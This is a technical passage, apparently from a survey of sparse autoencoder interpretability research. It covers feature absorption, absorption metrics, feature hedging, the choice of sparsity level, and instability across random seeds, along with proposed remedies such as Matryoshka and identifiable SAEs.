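Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction of the parent feature ("starts with S") and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction of the child ("short"). The proof assumes that the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, that each feature always has strength 1 when present, and that the child never appears without the parent. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

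| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ |
| Child latent | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent detects and reconstructs its own feature. At $\delta = 1$, the child latent reconstructs both features, and the parent latent is off whenever the child feature is present.

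If only the parent is present, the activation is $\mathbf{f}_1$. The parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0, so the output is exactly $\mathbf{f}_1$. If both are present, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, and the output is

$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

The child latent adds back exactly what the parent latent no longer contributes, and neither latent fires when neither feature is present. The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty can make one value better than another.

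With an L1 penalty, the cost is the sum of the latents' strengths. This is $2-\delta$ when both features are present and 1 when only the parent is. If these cases make up shares $p_{11}$ and $p_{10}$ of the inputs, the average cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 at full absorption.

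The proof slightly overstates the benefit of absorption, because it gives the child latent's decoder direction a length of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, while most SAEs fix this length at 1. With length 1, the child latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the penalty when both features are present is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds with a smaller reduction. If the penalty counts active latents instead, it doesn't fall until $\delta$ reaches 1 and the parent latent turns off.

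The proof compares only dictionaries of this one form, so it doesn't show that full absorption is the best of all possible solutions. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on artificial data with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. The SAE had four latents. When the features were independent, each latent matched one feature perfectly. When one of the rare features could appear only alongside the common one, the SAE learned the full absorption solution for that pair and still matched the other two features perfectly. Absorption therefore doesn't require an oversized dictionary, since this one had exactly as many latents as features.

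Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a batch TopK SAE, which instead fixes the average number of active latents per input, here at two. The data contained an average of 2.14 features per input, too many for each to activate its own latent every time. With absorption, the SAE needs only 1.9 active latents on average.

### Partial absorption

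Features in a real model don't always have the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary around 1, the parent latent often fired weakly where it had previously been silent:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

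In partial absorption, the child latent always adds the parent and child features in the same ratio, so it can't match changes in the parent's strength, and the parent latent makes up the difference.

These numbers fit the proof's formulas with $\delta$ at about 0.78. The child latent supplies 0.78 of the parent direction, which leaves 0.22 for the parent latent when the parent has strength 1 and 0.12 when it has strength 0.9. When the parent has strength 0.75, the child latent supplies slightly too much. The parent latent would need a negative activation to correct this, so it stays at zero and a small error remains.

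Absorption also weakens when the hierarchy has exceptions. In another experiment, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.32. When the child appeared alone, its latent fired at 0.95 and added about 0.3 of a parent feature that was absent. This error grows with $\delta$, so it limits how much absorption is worthwhile.

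Partial absorption reduces recall only if the weakened activation falls below the threshold for counting a latent as firing. A latent with an activation of 0.22 counts as detecting the parent concept if the threshold is zero, but not if it is half the latent's usual activation. In a JumpReLU SAE, the learned threshold could set the same weak activation to zero.

### How absorption affects completeness scores

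In one example, a parent feature is present in 25% of inputs and has four children, each present in 5% of inputs and never together. The parent appears without any of them in another 5% of inputs. All five features have strength 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has one latent for each.

| Children absorbed | Recall of parent latent | F1 of parent latent | Average F1 over all five concepts | Average active latents | Variance explained |
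|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 100% |

Variance explained and loss recovered can't detect absorption because the reconstruction stays perfect. Absorption can even raise both scores at a fixed L0, since another latent can fire in place of the absorbed one and reconstruct something else. In an attribution graph, the influence of "starts with S" would pass through the latent for "short" and count as explained, so neither the replacement score nor graph completeness would fall.

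Scores based on a reference list do fall, by an amount that depends on the list. The average F1 drops from 1 to 0.33 if the list contains only the parent, but only to 0.87 if it also contains the children, because their latents still fire exactly when their concepts are present. With a cutoff of 0.8, the parent counts as covered when one child is absorbed and as missing when two are.

A score that combines latents can recover the loss. The child latents fire only when the parent is present, so they have a precision of 1 for the parent, and together the five latents detect it every time. The rule for board reconstruction would therefore give a perfect score. But a researcher reading the labels would have to realise that "short" also detects words beginning with S, and find every other word latent that does the same. Chanin and colleagues warn that, for this reason, describing a model's behaviour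 may take many more latents than expected.

A single latent can have many exceptions. In the last row of the table, for example, the parent latent's encoder row is the parent direction minus the directions of all four children. In general, the condition for a ReLU latent to fire on a given set of inputs and no others is that a flat boundary can separate that set from the rest (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*). With thousands of dimensions, such a boundary can cut off a long list of unrelated words, so the exceptions need not follow any pattern a person would recognise.

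The table also suggests how absorption can grow with dictionary size. A dictionary can't absorb "starts with S" into a latent for "short" if it has no such latent. Larger dictionaries have latents for rarer words, and each new latent is another place where training can turn the general latent off. The new latents may represent real features, and they improve coverage of specific words, but they can also reduce the recall of a concept that the smaller dictionary detected well. Small dictionaries have a different problem, hedging, which the next section covers.

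### The absorption rate

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents, which are the best latent and any others that pass the k-sparse probe test for splitting (an F1 gain of more than 0.03).
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
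3. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would change the model's preference for the right letter. They used integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablation.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

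Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S words, the main latent misses 150 of them, and 60 of the missed words meet the last condition. The absorption rate is then 6%, though the latent misses 15% of the words. The other 90 misses could be absorption that the test doesn't detect or have another cause.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at individual cases, and they consider the exact values unimportant. They expect similar results with an F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, a similarity threshold from 0 to 0.05, and a lead of 0.5 to 3.0. The similarity threshold they chose is barely above the overlap of about 0.02 expected between random directions in this model, so it mainly saves computation by removing obviously unrelated latents, while the strong evidence comes from the effect on the model's answer.

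Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Absorption rates were higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at lower L0. The rates varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. These had absorption too, so it isn't specific to Google's model or to the JumpReLU method used in Gemma Scope. They had enough computing power to train only a few of these SAEs, which is enough to show that absorption occurs but not to compare methods.

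The rate can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer. In later layers, changing the activation at the word has little effect on the answer, whether or not a latent there has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in these layers.

They also consider the rate an underestimate in the layers where it works. It leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, because no single latent leads the others by enough to be counted. It also leaves out partial absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all.

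The test can also miss large exceptions. In the table above, when one child has been absorbed, adding its latent to the probe raises the F1 from 0.89 to 1. This increase is well over 0.03, so the test would count the child latent as one of the parent's main latents and report no absorption. If the main latent has a recall of about 0.9, this happens whenever a child accounts for more than about 6% of the parent's cases. It should rarely matter for spelling, where one word is a tiny share of the words that begin with a given letter. For a concept with only a few large children, the measured absorption rate could be zero even when the general latent misses most of its cases.

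### The revised score in SAEBench

A year later, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, revised the measure to include partial and shared absorption. Karvonen also led the earlier work on chess and Othello, and Chanin helped implement the new score.

The new score doesn't use ablation. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. If latent $i$ fires with strength $a_i$ and has decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe direction, the contribution is $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}$. For a word that the probe classifies correctly, the score is

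$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

A word's score is zero if the main latents supply all of the original activation's component along the probe direction. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

The score is 1 for a word like "short", where the main latent doesn't fire and another latent supplies the letter. In the partial absorption experiment, where the parent latent supplied 0.22 and the child latent 0.78, the score would be 0.78. The original rate would have counted that case as zero because the parent latent still fired. This difference matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs most absorption was partial, shared between several latents, or both. The score also works in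 every layer because it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

The score can count accidental overlap as absorption. With the benchmark's settings, a latent outside the main group counts as absorbing if it adds any positive amount of the probe direction. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the S direction and the main latent supplies 9. If 20 unrelated latents add 0.1 each and another 10 subtract 0.1 each, the total is exactly 10. The score leaves out the negative contributions, so it is 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, even though no latent has absorbed anything in the original sense. However, accidental overlap should increase with the number of active latents, and Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, so accidental overlap can't explain the main trend with sparsity.

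Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse with dictionary size for every type except Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and got only slightly worse. They found the same trend in the existing Gemma Scope dictionaries, which they tested at sizes from 16,000 to a million latents at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. As these dictionaries grew, absorption increased, but the loss-recovered score and the quality of automatic labels consistently improved. A researcher who used only those two scores would choose the largest dictionary, where the first-letter latents are least reliable.

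Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones had less data per latent. Some of the decline could come from undertraining, although better training can't remove the incentive in Chanin and colleagues' proof. The results for a much smaller language model, Pythia-160M, also looked substantially different on the tests that use known concepts, including absorption. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which probably represents concepts such as spelling less well.

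Neither measure gives the share of cases that a latent would miss in ordinary text. SAEBench takes its words from the model's vocabulary, so a common word counts as much as a rare one. But common words are the most likely to have their own latents, which can then absorb the first letter. For example, a latent might miss only 10 of 1,000 S words in the vocabulary, or 1%, but those 10 could make up 30% of the S words in a text.

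### Hierarchies beyond spelling

The argument for absorption applies to any pair of features where one implies the other. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of India and Asia, pig and mammal, and red and colour. The gaps in the 2023 Arabic-script latent may have been an early sign of absorption outside spelling.

Spelling is close to an ideal case for absorption because a word like "short" always begins with S. A more abstract concept, such as deception, may vary in strength and have only loose links to more specific features. Both conditions led to partial absorption in the artificial experiments, so the general latent for such a concept may often fire too weakly rather than not at all. Spelling also has known correct answers, and without them it is hard to tell whether a latent should have fired. The argument also depends on a hierarchy between concepts appearing in the firing patterns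 of the model's own features, which conflicts with a theory discussed in a later section.

Some work on families of concepts uses the word "absorption" for a different outcome. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study cases where a parent such as "fruit" and its children "apple", "banana" and "pear" all collapse into one shared direction. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, $k$ children present at once, and a scale $\alpha$ for what distinguishes each child, they calculate that a single shared latent is cheaper than separate child latents when $\lambda$ is above

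$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

We can get the same formula by comparing two losses. Separate latents incur a penalty of $k\lambda$ and leave no error, while one shared latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each child. In tests on artificial data, the switch between the two happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings.

This kind of absorption keeps the general concept and loses the specific ones, the opposite of what happens with "short". It leaves a reconstruction error, so it would lower the variance explained. It can't occur when only one child is present, because the threshold is then infinite. The formula therefore doesn't apply to the first-letter tests, where each token is a single word.

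*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test of the original kind, using several types of SAE trained on images. One of its measures is how often a parent latent is active when its child latent is. For example, "tennis" should fire whenever "tennis racket" does. A low rate is a sign of hard absorption, the paper's term for a parent turning off completely.

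Grandien and colleagues also look for soft absorption, where the parent latent gradually weakens as the child latent gets stronger. The encoder in Chanin and colleagues' proof behaves this way. If the parent has strength $m$ and the child has strength $c$, the parent latent fires at $m - \delta c$, or at zero if that is negative. Grandien and colleagues test for soft absorption by measuring whether the parent latent's activation rises or falls as its strongest child's activation increases. They conclude that both hard and soft absorption systematically damage the hierarchies in current SAEs, which is good evidence that the problem extends well beyond spelling.

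These measures don't require a list of true concepts, but they do require identifying which latents are parents and which are children. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tree SAE* that existing methods look for such pairs by assuming that a child fires only when its parent does. Full absorption violates this assumption, because "starts with S" is silent whenever "short" fires. A hierarchy built from latents that fire together would leave out this pair, so a measure that averages over its pairs would miss the worst cases of absorption.

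## Effects of sparsity level, random seed and training method

Absorption is more common at a lower L0 as well as in larger dictionaries, so size isn't the only setting that determines which concepts get a reliable latent. The random starting weights, the type of SAE and the amount of training data also matter. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the list of these concepts more stable, but they have tested most of them at a single dictionary size.

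### An L0 that is too low or too high

Researchers usually choose L0 to balance a short description against an accurate one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 also has a correct value, the average number of features present in an input.

The proof concerns two features at right angles and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. Suppose the features are "recipe" and "French", both with strength 1. A fifth of texts contain only "recipe", a fifth only "French", and a fifth both. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. On French recipes, the SAE can activate only one of these latents, which leaves a squared error of 1. The average squared error across all texts is therefore 0.2.

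Now let the "recipe" latent point partly towards "French", with a share $\alpha$ of "recipe" and $1-\alpha$ of "French". The average error becomes

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.2\,(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term comes from recipes in other languages and the second from French ones. The error is lowest, at 0.076, when $\alpha$ is about 0.62. Mixing the two features therefore removes more than 60% of the error.

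Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that training moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. They confirmed this in a simulation with five features, of which two were present on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, slightly below that average. The latents for four of the features gained a positive component of the fifth when it tended to appear with them, and a negative component when it tended not to. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

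In a larger simulation, an average of 11 out of 50 features were present. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so a researcher comparing them on reconstruction would reject the correct one. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features. An SAE trained with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training gave the right features, while starting too low and raising it left many wrong ones.

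Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should overlap more. They therefore calculate the average overlap between all pairs of the $M$ decoder directions and look for the L0 that minimises it:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)|$$

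In the simulations, the overlap between latents was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. These SAEs also did best on a set of over 100 probing tasks at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their latents mix features.

The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in another Gemma layer seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The test is also unlikely to detect absorption. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so even 30,000 pairs of strongly overlapping parent and child latents would barely change the average overlap.

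The correct L0 also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because a small dictionary has latents for only some of the features present. Comparing dictionaries at the same L0 isolates the effect of size on reconstruction, but that L0 can be too high for the smallest dictionary and too low for the largest. Some of the mixed latents in large dictionaries may therefore result from an L0 that is too low.

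### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Even at the best L0, the 25-latent SAEs mixed rarer features into the latents for common ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had studied this problem earlier with Tomáš Dulka, call it feature hedging. It occurs when a dictionary has too few latents for correlated features.

A simple calculation shows how much mixing to expect. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "recipe" but none for "French". The latent fires at strength 1 on every recipe and adds the "recipe" direction plus an amount $h$ of the "French" direction. The decoder's constant offset can also add some "French" to every text. The squared error is lowest when the total amount of "French" added equals the average amount present, both for recipes and for other texts. This gives

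$$h = P(\text{French} \mid \text{recipe}) - P(\text{French} \mid \text{no recipe})$$

If 30% of recipes and 5% of other texts are in French, $h$ is 0.25. The SAE then adds some "French" to every recipe, including those written in Korean. $h$ is zero if the features are independent and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

Hedging occurs because it reduces reconstruction error when the dictionary has no latent for a feature, while absorption occurs because it reduces the number or strength of active latents once the dictionary has one. They also affect completeness scores differently. Hedging raises variance explained, and in this example the recipe latent still fires on exactly the right texts, so its F1 is 1. But its decoder direction includes part of "French", so removing the latent to suppress recipes also removes some "French". A wider dictionary can fix this by adding a latent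 for "French", but extra latents create more opportunities for absorption, so there may be no size at which both problems are small.

### Two runs that differ only in seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with the same settings can still learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, differed.

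The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the latents once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents in the two Pythia dictionaries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. If each unmatched latent represents something different, the two Pythia dictionaries together contain nearly 52,000 distinct latents, though each has only 32,768.

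Even across nine dictionaries trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a test of how well the label predicted where the latent fired. The most similar latent in another run was unrelated. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run with the same dictionary size would find.

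The overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active per token, and rose with longer training. They also found more overlap in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs. The effect of dictionary size helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used small dictionaries, found a match for 94% of latents between dictionaries of equal size.

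Some published dictionaries may also look more alike than they otherwise would because of their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed.

### How much instability matters

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this pessimism is premature and that researchers should measure and improve consistency between runs. They measure consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity between paired latents, and TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations scored 0.80.

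This is consistent with the 42%, because an average similarity doesn't measure the share of latents that have a good match. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the latents would have no good match. The score also compares only decoder directions.

Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. Reconstruction must be perfect, the data must contain enough different combinations of features, and no two sets of $k$ latents may produce the same output. They simulated 16 features in eight dimensions with an SAE of the right size and sparsity, and the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. The guarantee doesn't apply to real SAEs because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

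Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to find which latents fail to reappear. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on more data reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

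Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their firing less often. Word fragments also appear much more often in the labels of unstable latents (39% compared with 11% for stable latents).

The unstable latents from one run together span a similar part of the activation space to those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs represent the same region with different axes. They tested this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents,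 but not that it accounts for all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

If this explanation is right, a score that combines latents should vary less between seeds than a score that requires a single latent for each concept. Variance explained should vary least, because any set of axes for the region can reconstruct it.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the smaller amounts gave loss-recovered scores close to the full run's. But under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, BatchTopK SAEs shared only 2% of their latents with the full run at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. In two of the paper's three example pairs of latents, both latents have the same index. That would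 be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, so the overlap might be lower with different seeds.

Two dictionaries that share few latents could therefore get nearly the same completeness score. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

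### What each type of SAE can detect

The activation function limits which concepts a latent can isolate. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at strengths 1, 3 and 5. A ReLU latent can fire on the strongest alone or on the two strongest, but not on only the middle one. A JumpReLU latent has the same limitation, although its threshold can separate strong activations from weak ones without reducing the strong ones.

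A TopK SAE selects latents by ranking their scores. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling an activation (measured from the SAE's centre) doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same latents fire whatever the activation's strength. Such an SAE can separate concepts that differ in direction but not concepts that differ only in strength. Unlike a BatchTopK SAE, a TopK SAE also activates the same number of latents on every token, however many features are present.

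These limits fit the earlier finding that TopK SAEs tend to divide curved features by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty use straight boundaries. A concept can therefore lack a good latent because the type of SAE can't isolate it. In that case, adding latents to the same type of SAE may only divide the concept into more pieces.

The type of SAE also affects stability, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2 with 16,384 latents:

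| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

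HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. Like the L1 penalty, it improves stability but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. JumpReLU balances the two better. It explains as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active latents but has only a third as many unstable latents.

In the TopK rows, a lower L0 makes the latents more stable across seeds but can also make them wrong. If training consistently favours mixing "recipe" with "French", runs with different seeds can learn the same mixture. A canonical concept list must stay the same between runs, but this stability doesn't guarantee that the list is correct.

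### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, target absorption directly. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how they work. Training divides the latents into an ordered series of groups. The first group must reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of all these errors:

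$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the "starts with S" latent stopped firing on the word "short", the first group would fail to reconstruct the S direction there, and no later latent could correct that error. Absorption therefore adds reconstruction error that it would not add in an ordinary SAE. This discourages absorption only between latents in different groups. If both latents are in the first group, the "short" latent can supply the S direction within that group's reconstruction, and the incentive for absorption returns.

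In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were the only type whose absorption rose just slightly with dictionary size. Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka SAEs also had less splitting and composition than other types, with competitive reconstruction. On several tests that use known concepts, Matryoshka SAEs performed as well or better as the dictionary grew.

The cost is that the first group is a narrow dictionary, so it has a reason to hedge. Take a parent feature whose child is present in a share $q$ of the parent's cases and never without it. In a narrow dictionary with only a parent latent, the best amount of the child direction to include is $q$. In a Matryoshka SAE with the parent latent in the first group and the child latent in the second, the two errors pull in different directions. The first group still benefits from some mixing, but the full dictionary can't subtract the unwanted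 part when the child is absent. If both errors have equal weight, the best amount is

$$h = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

For a $q$ of 0.3, this is about 0.18 instead of 0.3. Adding the child latent makes hedging weaker than in a narrow SAE but doesn't eliminate it. This calculation leaves out the sparsity limit and all other features, so it explains the incentive to hedge but doesn't predict how much hedging a trained SAE will have.

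The researcher also has to choose the group sizes. In the Matryoshka SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained, the first group had 1/32 of the latents, or 512 in a dictionary of 16,384 and 2,048 in one of 65,536. A general concept that ranked 1,000th in importance might be in the first group of the larger dictionary but not the smaller one. The set of protected concepts therefore depends on dictionary size unless the researcher fixes the number of latents in the early groups.

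### Tied encoder and decoder weights

Another possible remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent uses the same direction for its encoder row and its decoder. In the earlier absorption proof, the parent latent detects $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ but adds $\mathbf{f}_1$. Tied weights rule this out. If the parent latent has the direction $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$, rescaled to length 1, it also adds a negative amount of the child feature when only the parent is present. The squared error in that case is

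$$\frac{\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}$$

At full absorption, this is half the squared strength of the parent feature. Absorption therefore now carries a penalty in an SAE with a ReLU encoder.

TopK SAEs can show full absorption even with tied weights and no reconstruction error. Suppose $k$ is 1, the parent latent points along $\mathbf{f}_1$, and the child latent points halfway between the two features. When both features are present, the child latent scores 1.41 and the parent latent scores 1, so only the child latent fires, and it reconstructs the activation exactly. When only the parent feature is present, only the parent latent fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof about "recipe" and "French" also assumes tied weights, so tying them doesn't prevent mixing when L0 is too low. It makes the outcome depend more on choosing the right L0.

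Tied weights also stop an encoder row from avoiding interference between overlapping features, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy".

### Keeping latents that recur

If one run gives an unreliable list, a researcher can keep only the latents that appear in several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable latents. The extra training made some latents less stable again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

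Martin-Linares and Ling select latents by their effect on the model's predictions. They train a Matryoshka SAE and estimate each latent's importance from its activation and the gradient of the model's loss along its decoder direction. They keep the smallest set of latents from the innermost reconstruction that accounts for 90% of the total importance. The encoder rows of these latents form a frozen core for the next training cycle, and the remaining weights restart from random values.

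In one experiment, seven cycles were run on Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens. The cores chosen after the last two cycles had 197 latents in common. An SAE trained with a random core of the same size almost stopped using that core, while an SAE trained with the selected core kept using it. SAEs built around the selected core outperformed ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in several tests, including absorption, though automatic labels became much worse at the lowest L0 values.

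These 197 latents make up only 0.3% of the dictionary. Their recurrence is weaker evidence than finding the same latents by pooling independent seeds, because each cycle receives the encoder rows of the previous core. A latent that survives was still useful when Martin-Linares and Ling put it back, but a new run might not have found it independently. Selection also depended on sparsity. Among the values of $k$ they tried, many latents carried over into later cores only at 160 and 320. Freezing the encoder rows also doesn't freeze the latents' thresholds or decoder directions, so the same row can behave differently after retraining.

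### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, try to change the training problem so that independent runs reach the same answer. They point out that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because two encoders can describe an activation differently using the same directions. They therefore measure both the average similarity of paired directions and the overlap between the sets of latents that fire on the same input. The overlap is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

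They make three changes to a TopK SAE:

- Latents can have negative strengths, so the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions.
- A penalty discourages overlap between the directions of latents that are likely to be active together. For a set $S$ of such latents, it is the sum of their squared cosine similarities, $\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$.
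- The encoder revises its choice of latents over five steps, which lets it take account of interactions between them.

Nelson and colleagues prove that runs with low reconstruction error and little overlap of this kind must nearly agree, provided the features appear in varied enough combinations. They tested each change on artificial data and on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time:

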